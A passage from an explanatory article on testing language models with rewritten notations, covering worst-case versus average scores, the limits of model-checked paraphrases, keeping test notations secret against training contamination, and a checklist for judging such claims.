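However, chance alone lowers both figures as researchers add presentations. To correct the figure for the worst presentation, researchers can use half of the problems to identify that presentation and the other half to measure accuracy in it.

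For a claim about skill in general, the average across presentations is the better main result, together with break and repair rates and the repeat control. For a safety-critical use, the result on the worst presentation tested matters more, but an untested notation could produce a worse one.

### Variants written by a model

Language models can easily produce thousands of paraphrases, but checking them is hard because the best automatic tools for deciding whether two texts mean the same thing are also language models. The model that checks a faulty paraphrase may miss the error for the same reason that another model made it.

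Hao and colleagues estimated that their repeated judging would accept fewer than one flawed kernel rewrite in ten billion. They assumed that each judge had an error rate of at most 4% and multiplied the rates together. But the judges were all runs of o3, so they probably missed some of the same flaws, and the true rate could be far higher. The manual audit of 10% of the accepted rewrites is better evidence of their quality.

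A program should make the rewrite whenever exact rules exist, as they do for digits. A model can write candidate paraphrases, but it should not be one of the models being tested, and people should check at least a random sample. If 5% of the sample is faulty, the test can't establish a five-point drop until the faulty items are removed.

### Secret notations

If a notation is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident. Keeping it secret prevents this but makes it harder for others to find mistakes in the test. NIST has chosen to keep the test data secret in a new evaluation programme, which initially covers models that process images as well as text. The aim, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026), is to prevent models from being exposed to the data in advance.

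For invented digits, researchers can publish the program that generates the problems and draw new keys for each test. There are millions of possible keys, so practice with some of them is unlikely to help a model that only memorises. A developer could still train a model on thousands of random keys, and the model might learn to use any key. That would be a real skill, but it might not extend to other kinds of notation. To support a claim about notation in general, researchers therefore need to keep at least one kind of notation secret until the test. They can release it afterwards so that others can check the results, then replace it for the next test.

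### A checklist for judging a claim

- Does the claim name the skill and the notations it covers?
- Does the rewrite preserve the answer, and who or what checked this?
- Do the two versions have similar numbers, lengths and token counts?
- Can the model read and write the new notation, and did the researchers measure this on the same problems?
- Does the scoring accept a correct answer in any format?
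- How many results flip when the model attempts the same version twice?
- How many separate problems are there, if all versions of a problem count as one?
- If the claim is that notation makes no difference, did the researchers show that the effect is small, or did they only fail to find one?
- Could the model write out its reasoning or run code, and does the conclusion take this into account?
- Could the model have practised the notation in training?
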